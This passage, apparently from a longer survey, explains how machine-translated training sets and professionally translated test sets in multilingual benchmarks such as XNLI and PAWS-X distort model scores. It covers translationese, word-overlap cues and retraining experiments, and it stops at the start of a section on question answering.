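# How machine-translated training sets and professionally translated test sets distort multilingual benchmark results

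## How translated benchmarks are built, and where the mismatch comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Many benchmarks for languages other than English consist of items translated from English rather than newly written. Their builders often used translation software for the large set of examples that models learn from, and professional translators for the small set that tests them. Software and professionals leave different traces in a text, so a model's score in Turkish or Thai depends partly on its command of the language and partly on how closely its training text resembles the test text.

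For many languages, researchers commonly use translated datasets both to evaluate large language models and to train them to follow instructions, often because they have no practical alternative (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026, *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*).

### Training, development and test sets

A translated benchmark usually has three parts. The model learns the task from the training set. Developers use the development set to choose between versions of the model, for instance when deciding when to stop training. The test set, which the model has not seen, gives the reported score. Learning the task takes many examples, whereas a few thousand test items are enough for a stable average. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), a collection of nine tasks in 40 languages, lists 392,702 training examples, 2,490 development examples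 and 5,010 test examples for one task.

These proportions determine which parts of a dataset are translated by people and which by machine. PAWS-X (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. Professionals translated 4,000 of the 16,000 English evaluation pairs into six languages, which came to 48,000 sentences. The paper cites "time and cost constraints" for leaving out the rest. Translating the 49,401 training pairs by hand would have meant about 593,000 more sentences, and the team used a machine translation service instead.

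Some builders skip translated training data. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) argue in *MLQA* that multilingual training data for question answering is useful but not strictly necessary, while evaluation data is a "must-have". On that view, the money should go to the test set, and a model can learn the task from English data.

### XNLI, the model case

The practice of pairing machine-translated training data with hand-translated test data owes much to XNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled neutral. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". In a Korean dataset derived from XNLI, the same premise contradicts "You need to stay in this place exactly!" and is neutral with respect to "You can go home if you like".

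*XNLI* (Conneau, Rinott and colleagues, 2018) began with 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, the magazine *Slate* and the 1922 novel *Captain Blood*. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, which gave 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then labelled each pair again, and the majority vote became the official label. At least three of the five votes agreed for 93% of the pairs.

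Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages, including French, German, Swahili and Urdu. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, so that context from the premise could not influence the translation of the hypothesis. The team copied the English label to every translation. Each of the 15 languages has 2,490 development items and 5,010 test items.

The team gave several reasons for translating instead of writing new items in each language. Translation keeps the content as similar as possible across languages, and it let the team use the crowd workers who had already proved reliable in English. It also lets researchers pair a premise in one language with a hypothesis in another.

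For training, XNLI uses MultiNLI, an older English dataset with the same design. Conneau and colleagues machine-translated it into each language with their company's internal systems. Translation quality varied widely. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a translation shares word sequences with a human reference, the systems reached 49.3 from English into French but only 15.8 into Arabic. BLEU scores are hard to compare between languages because vocabulary and word structure differ, but a gap this large suggests that the training text differs from the professionally translated test text more in some languages than in others.

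### Who translated which part

Later benchmarks used variations of this method. XQuAD and MLQA both test extractive question answering, in which the model marks the answer span, the part of a passage that answers a question. Both take their training data from SQuAD, an English dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019) introduced XQuAD, for which professionals translated 240 SQuAD passages and their 1,190 questions into ten languages. KorNLI, the Korean inference dataset, comes from *KorNLI and KorSTS* (Ham, Choe and colleagues, 2020). For *Slovene SuperGLUE Benchmark* (2022), Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja translated an English suite of eight language-understanding tasks and kept six of them.

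| Benchmark | Training set | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MultiNLI, 392,702 pairs: English original, plus machine translations | 2,490 pairs per language: professional translators | 5,010 pairs per language: professional translators |
| PAWS-X | 49,401 pairs: English, plus machine translations | About 2,000 pairs per language: professional translators | About 2,000 pairs per language: professional translators |
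| XQuAD | None of its own; uses English SQuAD | None of its own | 1,190 questions and 240 passages per language: professional translators |
| MLQA | None of its own; uses English SQuAD, which the builders also machine-translated for comparison | Questions: professional translators. Passages: existing Wikipedia text | Questions: professional translators. Passages: existing Wikipedia text |
| KorNLI | 942,854 pairs: machine translation | 2,490 pairs: machine translation corrected by professionals | 5,010 pairs: machine translation corrected by professionals |
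| Slovene SuperGLUE | Small tasks: people. Large tasks: machine translation, with a small part by people | Same mixture | Only items translated by people count towards the score |

Ham and colleagues label the translation of KorNLI's development and test sets "Human", but their translators worked by post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation, and left 47% of the sentences unchanged. They say this procedure was meant partly to keep the training and evaluation data consistent. KorNLI therefore probably has a smaller mismatch than XNLI, but its test set is itself close to machine output.

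MLQA is harder to classify because its questions are professional translations, while its passages may be original text (text that is not a translation) or volunteers' translations. To avoid the unnatural passages that translation can produce, Lewis and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences that occur with the same meaning in several languages, and kept the paragraphs around them. They concede, though, that Wikipedia volunteers often translate such articles from English, occasionally starting from a machine draft.

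The Slovene suite's budget limited human translation to about 120,000 words. That covered the three smallest tasks in full, but only 92 of the 9,427 training items and 30 of the 3,245 test items in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. With 30 test items, a single answer changes the score by more than three points.

### What sets translated text apart

*Translationese* is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. The Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986, and Kunz and colleagues repeat his example. English often combines an adjective with an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". The literal Swedish translation, *en fånig sak hände*, is understandable, but a Swedish writer would more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". Constructions with "thing" are therefore more common in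 Swedish translated from English than in text originally written in Swedish.

Researchers usually divide translationese into four tendencies, which *Post-editese* (2019) sets out before comparing kinds of translation:

- Simplification: translators use a narrower vocabulary and avoid rare words.
- Explicitation: they spell out what the source left implicit, for example by adding "therefore".
- Normalisation: they prefer standard, conventional phrasing.
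- Interference: features of the source language carry over, as in the Swedish example.

These differences can occur even in good translations. Wintner (2016), in *Translationese*, describes them as a statistical phenomenon, visible across many sentences even where each one is acceptable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, built a measure that ranks translations of the same sentence from less to more translationese, and found that it correlates only weakly with the usual scores for translation quality. A builder who checks only quality can therefore miss translationese. Its cause is still under study. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes that it reflects the mental load of translating.

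People and software produce different amounts and kinds of translationese, and this difference matters for benchmarks. Across three datasets and five translation directions, *Post-editese* reports that post-edited text is simpler and more normalised than text translated from scratch by people, and shows more interference from the source language. Kunz and colleagues compared versions of 600 film and television subtitles in Swedish. Distinct words made up 33.0% of all words in the version by OPUS-MT, a small translation system, 34.8% in the version by the language model GPT-5 and 35.0% in the version by their human annotator. The annotator had picked sentences in which OPUS-MT showed translationese, so the sample exaggerates that system's faults. The figures still suggest that the style of machine translation varies between systems, and that a training set translated in 2018 may differ more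 from human translation than one translated today.

### Three ways to transfer a task to another language

A builder with English training data and a test set in another language, such as Urdu, can use them together in three standard ways. In *zero-shot transfer*, the builder trains a multilingual model on the English data and tests it directly in Urdu. In *translate-train*, the builder machine-translates the training data into Urdu and trains the model on the translation. In *translate-test*, the builder trains the model in English and machine-translates the Urdu test items into English before testing.

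| Method | Text the model learns from | Text in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Original English | Human translation |
| Translate-train | Machine translation | Human translation |
| Translate-test | Original English | Machine translation into English |

The training and test text do not match in any row. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) pointed this out in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, after researchers had spent two years comparing the three methods on XNLI as if only the language changed. Their retraining experiments showed that the mismatch shifts scores by several points. With translate-test on XNLI, every item began as an English sentence, which a professional translated into Urdu and software translated back into English. The model therefore reads English that has been translated twice, even though the dataset contains the original sentence.

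In 2018, Conneau and colleagues reported that their best translate-test scores were about three points below the English score. They listed translation errors, changes in style and artifacts of machine translation among the possible causes. A *translation artifact* is a pattern that translation adds to or removes from a dataset and that changes model scores.

### How the scores work

For tasks with fixed labels, such as inference and paraphrase detection, researchers report accuracy, the share of items that the model labels correctly. Question answering needs other measures because an answer can be partly right. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives credit for overlap. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference words that the model found:

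F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One reference answer in XQuAD is "burning combustible materials". A model that answers "combustible materials" has P = 1 and R = 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8, while its EM is 0. The final F1 is the average over all questions. The scoring program normally ignores capitals, punctuation and English articles. Lewis and colleagues adapted these rules for MLQA, for example by also removing Spanish, German and Vietnamese articles and using a separate method to split Chinese text. EM is stricter than F1, so it is more sensitive to a reference span that begins or ends one word too early or too late.

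To summarise how much a model loses outside English, Hu and colleagues use the *cross-lingual transfer gap*: the English score minus the average score in the other languages. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) gives it as a formula, which for a model trained in English and tested in n other languages comes to:

gap = E(English) − (1/n) × [E(language 1) + … + E(language n)]

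where E is the model's score on the test set in that language. On PAWS-X, multilingual BERT, a model pre-trained on text in 104 languages, scored 93.5% in English and 78.6% on average in the six others after training in English, a gap of 14.9 points. It is tempting to read this as the cost of changing language. But the English items never went through a translator and all the others did, so the gap also contains whatever the change in the kind of text costs.

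The comparison between methods has the same flaw. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on machine-translated examples, its average score on languages other than English rose to 84.2%, and they concluded that machine-translated data helps. But unlike the old training data, the new data was both translated and in the test language, so the scores alone cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

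### Four sources of distortion

Translation can distort a benchmark score in four ways, which call for different remedies.

Style mismatch is the difference between the translationese in the training text and that in the test text. It can occur even when the translations contain no errors. A model can lose points because the test sentences look unfamiliar, or outscore a competitor because its training data happens to resemble them more closely. Translating the parts of an item separately adds to the problem. In one German pair from PAWS-X, the first sentence keeps the English name "Slovak" and the second has *Slowake*. In a Chinese pair, the names of three organisations stay in English in one sentence and appear in Chinese in the other. Both translations are defensible, but the paired sentences share fewer words than they do in English, and models for these tasks rely heavily on shared words.

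Broken labels occur when translation changes the meaning and the copied label no longer fits. Conneau and colleagues found an item in which "upright" followed from "standing" in English, but the Chinese translation said "sitting upright", which turned the entailment into a contradiction. Ham and colleagues describe a premise containing "sir", whose Korean equivalent is gender-neutral, so the hypothesis about "the man" no longer follows. The sample item that Artetxe and colleagues print to illustrate XQuAD has the same fault. The English question asks for another name, aside from "firebox", for the space where fuel burns, and the answer is "combustion chamber". The Spanish question asks for another name aside from *cámara de combustión*, but the marked answer is still *cámara de combustión*, so a model that answers the Spanish question correctly gets no credit.

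It is not certain how common such faults are. The XNLI team asked two bilingual annotators to relabel samples of 100 items, and they recovered the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This is reassuring for French, but the team's software also translated best into French, so other languages may have more faults. Samples of that size could also easily miss a difference of several points, and the check covered only the professional translations, not the far larger machine-translated training set.

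Misplaced answer spans affect only question answering. Translation changes word order, so the answer has to be located again in the translated passage. For XQuAD, translators kept markers in the text to show where each answer began and ended. For their machine-translated SQuAD, Lewis and colleagues put the answer in quotation marks before translation and discarded the roughly 5% of items in which it could not be located afterward. Others rely on span projection, an automatic search for the matching words, which can select the wrong ones. Answer boundaries can shift even in careful work. For example, one XQuAD answer is "solar" in English but *energía solar* in Spanish.

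Imported content is whatever a translated item keeps from the culture or language of its source. The Swahili version of XNLI, for example, still contains sentences about American government and American telephone calls. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that a translated dataset cannot capture cultural differences between speakers. The task itself may also depend on English. In one part of the original SuperGLUE, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in boards nailed over windows. Slovene has two unrelated words for these, *hrana* and *deske*, which gives the answer away, and Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja dropped the task from the Slovene version. Both the training and test sets contain imported content, so matching their styles doesn't remove it. Its effect shows up only when researchers test the same models on a native dataset,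 one that people wrote and labelled in the language itself.

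## Retraining experiments on inference and paraphrase tasks

A retraining experiment can separate the effect of the language from the effect of translated text. The experimenter keeps the model, the test set and the number of training examples fixed, and changes only the version of the training text. Artetxe and colleagues did this for natural language inference in 2020, and most later work on the subject starts from their results.

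### One training set in several versions

The team used two of the strongest models of the time, the English model RoBERTa and its multilingual counterpart XLM-R, which was pre-trained on text in 100 languages. Both learn a task by fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples. Many current models answer from instructions alone, so the effect sizes below apply to an earlier generation of models.

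The training data was MultiNLI, the English set behind XNLI, in three forms:

- the original English;
- back-translated English, which software had translated into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English;
- machine-translated Spanish or Finnish.

The software translated each premise and hypothesis separately, as XNLI's professional translators had done. When a premise appeared with several hypotheses, the team reused the same translation, so every version had the same number of examples and distinct sentences. They trained each model five times on each version, from different random starting points, and averaged the scores.

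Finnish was a useful choice because it is not one of XNLI's 15 languages. If a model improves after training on Finnish, the improvement cannot come from training in the test language.

The table gives average accuracy (%) across the 15 languages of the XNLI development set. In the zero-shot column, XLM-R processes the test items directly in each language, whatever language it was trained in.

| Training text | RoBERTa, translate-test | XLM-R, translate-test | XLM-R, zero-shot |
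|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| English back-translated through Spanish | 81.7 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| English back-translated through Finnish | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | – | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | – | 80.5 | 83.4 |

Every translated training set beat the original by 1.9 to 4.6 points, and the standard deviation across the five runs never exceeded 0.6. The gains came almost entirely from the translated test items. With back-translation through Finnish, RoBERTa rose from 70.5% to 77.6% on Hindi and from 66.8% to 73.6% on Urdu, but only from 91.2% to 91.4% on English, where XNLI's test items are original text.

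On XNLI's Spanish items, XLM-R scored 85.5% after training on original English and 87.3% after training on machine-translated Spanish, the usual translate-train method. Training on machine-translated Finnish gave 86.9%, so 1.4 of the 1.8 points that translate-train gained in Spanish were available without any Spanish task data. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from training on translated text, whereas researchers had assumed that translate-train works because the model trains in the language of the test.

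The translate-test results, where the model reads machine-translated English, allow a similar comparison. XLM-R scored 0.8 points lower when trained on machine-translated Finnish than when trained on back-translated English, and 3.4 points lower when trained on original English. Training on untranslated text therefore lowered the score more than training in the wrong language.

### How separate translation lowers word overlap

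Artetxe and colleagues attribute these results to word overlap, the share of words that the premise and hypothesis have in common. An invented pair, labeled entailment in every row, illustrates the steps.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words found in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | The old woman bought a car at the market near the station. | The old woman bought a car. | 6 of 6 |
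| Human translation into Spanish | La anciana compró un coche en el mercado cerca de la estación. | La señora mayor adquirió un automóvil. | 2 of 6 |
| Machine translation back into English | The old woman bought a car in the market near the station. | The elderly lady purchased an automobile. | 1 of 6 |

The English hypothesis repeats the first six words of the premise. Such pairs are common in inference datasets because a crowd worker can make an entailed hypothesis by leaving out part of the premise, as Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) note in *XNLIeu*, a Basque version of XNLI. A model trained on these pairs learns that shared words signal entailment.

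The translator of the hypothesis has not seen the premise and picks different words for the woman, the purchase and the car. Both Spanish sentences are correct and the label still holds, but the pair has lost most of its shared words, so a model trained on original English is more likely to answer "neutral". With translate-test, software translates the pair again and can make the wording differ even more. This example is exaggerated, since translators often choose the same word, but a small average drop in shared words is enough to change many borderline answers.

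When software translates training data sentence by sentence, entailed pairs share fewer words, as they do in the translated test sets. A model trained on this data learns to rely less on word overlap, and the test items more closely resemble what it was trained on.

There is good evidence that models use the cue. *UNMASK* (2026) tested BERT-base, an English model from 2018, on pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. After ordinary training, the model scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on these pairs, with wide variation between runs. It nearly always labelled these pairs as entailment.

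The drop in overlap is less directly documented. Artetxe and colleagues infer it from how the translators worked and support it with the labels the models chose. Each of XNLI's three labels applies to a third of its pairs. After training on original English, XLM-R labelled 32.4% of the English pairs as entailment, close to the true share. In the other 14 languages, it labelled only 27.0% of pairs as entailment and 37.8% as neutral. After training on English back-translated through Finnish, it labelled 33.1% of pairs in those languages as entailment and 32.9% as neutral. The overlap account predicts this change. Conneau and colleagues had chosen translation partly to keep the languages comparable, but hiding the premise from the translator probably changed the overlap, one of the properties models depend on most.

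### Stress tests

To see what else the translated training data had changed, the team ran their models on the NLI Stress Tests, a set of English tests that each target one skill or weakness. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy (%).

| Test | Original English training | Back-translated through Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 72.9 | 56.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | 65.7 | 57.2 |
| Misleading word overlap | 64.9 | 80.6 |
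| Misleading negation words | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Length mismatch | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Spelling errors | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Training on back-translated text made RoBERTa much less easily misled by shared words, as the overlap account predicts, and by negation words, which models tend to treat as signs of contradiction. XLM-R changed in the same direction. But the models also became much worse at handling antonyms and numbers, so translated training text is not better in every respect. The improvements raise XNLI scores, while XNLI has too few items that test antonyms and numbers for the losses to show in the average.

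### Correcting the skewed labels

If the trouble lies in how often a model picks each label, a simple adjustment should recover part of the loss without retraining. For each item, the model computes a score z for every label c, and picks the label with the highest value of

z(c) + b(c)

where b(c) is a constant for that label. Artetxe and colleagues left the trained model alone and changed the constants for each language, one label at a time, until the predictions contained the right share of each label.

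RoBERTa trained on the original English data improved from 77.7% to 80.6% in translate-test, and XLM-R trained on the same data improved from 81.0% to 82.4% in zero-shot transfer. The models trained on translated data gained at most half a point, because the labels they predicted were already nearly in proportion.

The adjustment requires knowing how many test items carry each label, which would not be known in a fair test. The authors call it "a form of cheating" and use it only for analysis. For their final results, they set the constants on the development set and scored the separate test set, where the adjustment added 0.6 points for RoBERTa and 0.5 for XLM-R, both trained on translated data.

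The analysis version also allows a rough estimate of how much of the effect the skewed labels explain. Before correction, RoBERTa scored 4.6 points higher when trained on back-translated text than on the original. Correcting both trained models reduced the difference to 2.2 points. For XLM-R, it fell from 2.4 to 1.4. About half of the effect therefore comes from a wrong balance between labels. The rest consists of errors that no constant can correct, and the experiment does not show whether these also come from overlap or from other features of translated text.

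### A test set written in Spanish

More varied training material could also explain the results so far. Back-translation paraphrases the training sentences, and training on paraphrases is a common way to make a model more robust. Singh and colleagues found in 2019 that replacing parts of the training examples with translations improved cross-lingual scores, and they attributed the improvement to this kind of data augmentation.

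To test this, Artetxe and colleagues needed an inference test set originally written in a language other than English. They knew of none, so they built one in Spanish. They took premises from five Spanish-language websites: a newspaper, an economics forum, a celebrity magazine, a literature blog and a consumer magazine. Native speakers wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each premise. The set has 2,490 items, as many as XNLI's development set. Professional translators and the team's own translation software each produced an English version. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy (%) on all three versions.

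| Training text | Original Spanish | Human translation into English | Machine translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| English back-translated through Spanish | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| English back-translated through Finnish | 80.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 81.3 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 81.1 | 78.3 | 78.9 |

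On the original Spanish items, models trained on the translated sets score between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above models trained on the original English. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.3, so the gain has nearly vanished. It returns when the items are translated into English, at 0.8 to 1.3 points for human translation. RoBERTa, which can process only the English versions, gained up to 1.8 points. The benefit therefore depends on whether the test items were translated, not on their language.

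Data augmentation does not explain these results well. It works by giving the model more examples or more varied ones, but here every version had the same number of examples and the same number of distinct sentences. A model that had become more robust in general should also do better on untranslated text, but performance did not improve on XNLI's original English items or on the new Spanish ones.

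The control covers only one language, which is closely related to English and has excellent translation software, and the gains on its translated versions are smaller than those on XNLI. However, a later Basque dataset provides similar evidence. Heredia and colleagues found that the advantage of translate-train over zero-shot transfer was about two points smaller on items that Basque speakers had written than on translated ones.

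### Effect on the transfer gap and on the ranking of methods

The cross-lingual transfer gap on XNLI, here the English score minus the average of the 14 other languages, depends on the training text. The zero-shot results of Artetxe and colleagues give two values for XLM-R:

- original English training: 90.4 − 80.4 = 10.0 points
- machine-translated Finnish training: 90.2 − 82.9 = 7.3 points

Both rows use the same pre-trained model, so what it learned about Swahili or Thai in pre-training is unchanged. Changing the training text removes more than a quarter of the gap. RoBERTa's translate-test gap falls further, from 14.4 to 9.7 points, because its test items have been translated twice.

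The paper concludes that moving from original to translated text can lower a model's score much more than moving between languages. Its translate-test comparison supports this, with a loss of 3.4 points from translated text and 0.8 from the change of language. The zero-shot gap does not support it, since 7.3 of its 10 points remain after retraining. Some of that remainder could still come from a mismatch in translation method, because the Finnish training text was machine-translated and the test items were professionally translated. The experiment included no human-translated training data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

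The training text also affected which method came first. The best published results on XNLI's test set had been 77.8% for translate-test, 80.1% for zero-shot transfer, and 82.4% for training on translations into all the languages (translate-train). With translated training text and corrected labels, translate-test reached 82.1% and zero-shot transfer 82.9%. Zero-shot transfer moved from second to first, with translate-test less than a point behind. This undermines the older ranking, in which only translate-train benefited from translated training text. Zero-shot transfer's half-point lead over translate-train is not decisive, however, because the translate-train figure comes from an earlier paper and had no label correction.

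### Whether the fault lies in the English data

Artetxe and colleagues point out that one could argue the English dataset is flawed and translation partly corrects it, although the term "translation artifact" implies the opposite. Words shared by the premise and hypothesis are not a good reason to infer entailment. They predict the label in MultiNLI only because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, so the artifact was in the English data from the start, and translating the two sentences separately weakens it. On this view, the translated test items are fairer, and English scores of around 90% are inflated.

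The stress tests give this view some support, since training on translated text made models less dependent on a bad cue. But the results on antonyms and numbers count against it, because the same training also damaged skills that inference requires. The dispute matters less for someone reading a benchmark table. Whether the artifact is in the English items or the translated ones, the two sets differ in more than language, so the gap between their scores reflects the artifact as well as the language difference. The paper recommends that builders make the test sets consistent by writing original items in every language, translating from a language other than English into all the rest, or letting translators see the whole item. More recently, *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) takes up the distinction for Chinese benchmarks, separating cues inherited from the English source from noise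 added by translation.

### Better translation software and other tasks

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, replaced XNLI's 2018 translations with output from NLLB, a much stronger open translation model, and extended the comparison to six tasks. With RoBERTa trained on original English, translate-test accuracy on XNLI rose from 76.8% to 79.9%. Translate-train gained only 0.2 points, or 1.0 when the software sampled more varied translations. Translation errors evidently do more harm in test data than in training data, where a model can average over them.

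Their most useful result for the overlap account comes from adapting NLLB to the task's text in two ways. One version translated each sentence separately and reached 80.8% on XNLI. The other translated the premise and hypothesis together and reached 83.8%. Both versions were trained on the same task data, and RoBERTa was still trained on the original English, so most of the three-point difference probably comes from more consistent wording within each pair.

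They also changed the training text, as in 2020. They machine-translated each English example into every language of the task and back, then trained RoBERTa on both the back-translated and original examples. The table gives translate-test accuracy (%).

| Task | Original English training | With back-translated examples added |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, inference | 79.9 | 85.2 |
| PAWS-X, paraphrases | 87.3 | 89.9 |
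| MARC, star ratings of Amazon reviews | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| XCOPA, causes and effects | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| XStoryCloze, story endings | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| EXAMS, school exam questions | 36.3 | 36.2 |

Unlike the 2020 experiment, this one did not hold the amount of data fixed. For XNLI, the model was trained on up to 15 versions of each example, so part of the 5.3-point gain may come from ordinary data augmentation. The gain on MARC also needs a different interpretation, because MARC is not a translated benchmark. Customers wrote its reviews in their own languages, and the mismatch arises only when the experimenter translates them into English for the test.

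The ranking of methods changed again when the team adapted both the translation software and the training data for translate-test. With XLM-R used for both methods, plain translate-test scored 79.3% on XNLI, five points below translate-train at 84.3%. The adapted version scored 84.6%. Replacing XLM-R with RoBERTa, which is better at English, raised the score to 85.9%, and using the newer English model DeBERTa raised it to 86.7%. This reversal did not hold on every task. DeBERTa with translate-test led XLM-R with translate-train by 13.7 points on XCOPA, where a strong English model helps with common-sense reasoning, but trailed it by 1.6 on MARC. For tasks in which the model labels individual words, *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that zero-shot transfer with XLM-R beat both translation methods.

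To explain the differences between tasks, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues split the damage from machine translation into two parts. Let A(x, y) be a model's accuracy after training on text x and testing on text y:

information lost = ½ × [A(original, original) − A(back-translated, back-translated)]

text mismatch = ½ × [A(back-translated, back-translated) − A(original, back-translated)]

In the first line, training and test text match in both terms, so a drop must come from meaning or cues that translation removed. In the second, the test text stays the same and only its match with the training text changes. The halves are there because back-translation runs the text through the software twice, and the authors assume that each pass does equal harm. They applied the formulas to test sets in English and 15 other languages. Lost information was usually the larger part, and the mismatch was largest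 on XNLI. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from XNLI, the dataset on which researchers have studied the effect most. The 2020 team found smaller and less consistent effects in question answering.

The formulas leave out any mismatch that human translators introduced into a benchmark. Measuring that would require both translated and original items for each task, which the authors did not have.

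### Mismatch without sentence pairs

Word overlap can mislead a model only when the model compares two texts. In *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, Oh, Ko and Yun (2022) studied single-text tasks using MARC and MLDoc, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Both have training and test data that people wrote in each language. The team trained multilingual BERT on this data, either as written or back-translated, and always added the original English examples. They then tested it on the original items and on their machine translations into English. The table gives average accuracy (%), with MLDoc at its smallest and largest training sizes.

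| Dataset | Training text | Original test items | Machine-translated test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARC | Original | 62.0 | 56.2 |
| MARC | Back-translated | 60.4 | 56.8 |
| MLDoc, 1,000 examples | Original | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| MLDoc, 1,000 examples | Back-translated | 90.6 | 87.7 |
| MLDoc, 10,000 examples | Original | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| MLDoc, 10,000 examples | Back-translated | 93.4 | 89.4 |

Models trained on original text score 1.1 to 1.6 points higher on original items, while models trained on back-translated text score 0.1 to 0.6 points higher on translated items. The advantage on translated items is too small to mean anything alone, but its direction is the same in all three comparisons. If back-translation merely degraded the training data, it would lower scores on both kinds of items. Some mismatch effect therefore exists even without sentence pairs, at around a point in these tasks,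 well below the effect on XNLI.

Oh and colleagues also used the artifacts to improve accuracy. They trained multilingual BERT on English and machine-translated data, ran it on each test item both in its own language and in English translation, and averaged the two sets of probabilities. XNLI accuracy was 74.7% on the items as given, 75.3% on the English translations and 76.8% with the average. Adding a training method that brings the model's representations of original and translated examples with the same label closer together raised the last figure to 77.7%. Averaging predictions from two versions of an item often helps for reasons unrelated to translation, so the gain is weaker evidence for the mismatch than the comparison in the table.

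### PAWS-X, where overlap gives nothing away

PAWS-X is a harder test of the overlap account because its sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have identical words but different meanings. Yang and colleagues report 52.7% accuracy for a model that only compares words and was trained on machine-translated data, which is lower than the score of about 55% from always answering "not a paraphrase".

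Since overlap does not predict the label in the English training data, a model is less likely to learn it as a cue, and a drop in overlap should lower accuracy less than on XNLI. PAWS-X's translators also worked on each sentence separately, and some errors that occurred in only half of the languages came from names translated in two different ways. But Yang and colleagues note that the translated pairs still have high overlap. The 2023 results are consistent with a smaller effect on PAWS-X. When the adapted software translated both sentences of a pair together instead of separately, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on PAWS-X, from 86.9% to 87.8%, compared with three points on XNLI.

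Translated training data nevertheless helps on PAWS-X about as much as on XNLI. XLM-R rose from 87.1% in zero-shot transfer to 90.7% with translate-train. The original results for multilingual BERT suggest why a mismatch in text may not be the main reason:

| Test language | Zero-shot (%) | Translate-train (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 85.2 | 89.3 | 4.1 |
| Spanish | 86.0 | 89.0 | 3.0 |
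| German | 82.2 | 85.3 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 75.8 | 82.3 | 6.5 |
| Japanese | 70.5 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Korean | 71.7 | 79.9 | 8.2 |

The gains are two to three times as large in the languages furthest from English. This could be because the model benefits from practice in the language itself. Names may also cause more trouble when translators have to choose between two scripts, and machine-translated training data may prepare the model for this. Training on all seven languages at once gave the best average, 87.2%, but it also multiplied the number of examples. Only a control like the Finnish one, with a fixed amount of data in a language outside the test, could separate these explanations, and the published PAWS-X comparisons lack it.

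### Newer models

No one appears to have rerun the full 2020 design on models from 2025 or 2026. Borchert, Vulić and colleagues (2025) ran the closest retest in *Language Fusion for Parameter-Efficient Cross-lingual Transfer*. They compared the three standard methods on XNLI, using two older multilingual models and two large language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They translated with NLLB and averaged the results over five runs.

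| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Translate-test (%) | Translate-train (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 77.0 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| mT5-XL | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.4 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.5 | 80.0 | 84.9 |

Translate-train still scores highest for every model. Its advantage over zero-shot transfer is 3.3 points for Llama and 4.4 for Gemma, compared with 3.5 for XLM-R. The pattern that the 2020 paper set out to explain therefore also appears in the newer models. These results don't establish whether the paper's explanation still holds, because the translated data was again in the test language and the models trained on it after they had already trained on English. The language match or the additional training could also account for the advantage.

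Evidence on the mechanism in newer models is indirect. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal representations of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several models built to compare texts. Each model was given a sentence, a paraphrase with different wording, and a sentence with nearly the same words but another meaning. The models often represented the similarly worded sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and instruction training reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models tended to do worse on inference tasks built around metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words, although those pairs also tended to have longer sentences.

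Neither result shows that current models lose points on XNLI because translators worked on the sentences separately. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that nearly all research on altered inputs in inference tasks predates instruction-tuned models, which researchers normally test without training them on the task. A model tested this way has no MultiNLI training set that could differ from the test set. It may still rely on words shared between the two sentences because of its general training. If so, separately translated pairs would still be harder for it than the English originals, and the measured transfer gap would still be too large.

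## How machine translation misplaces answers in question-answering data
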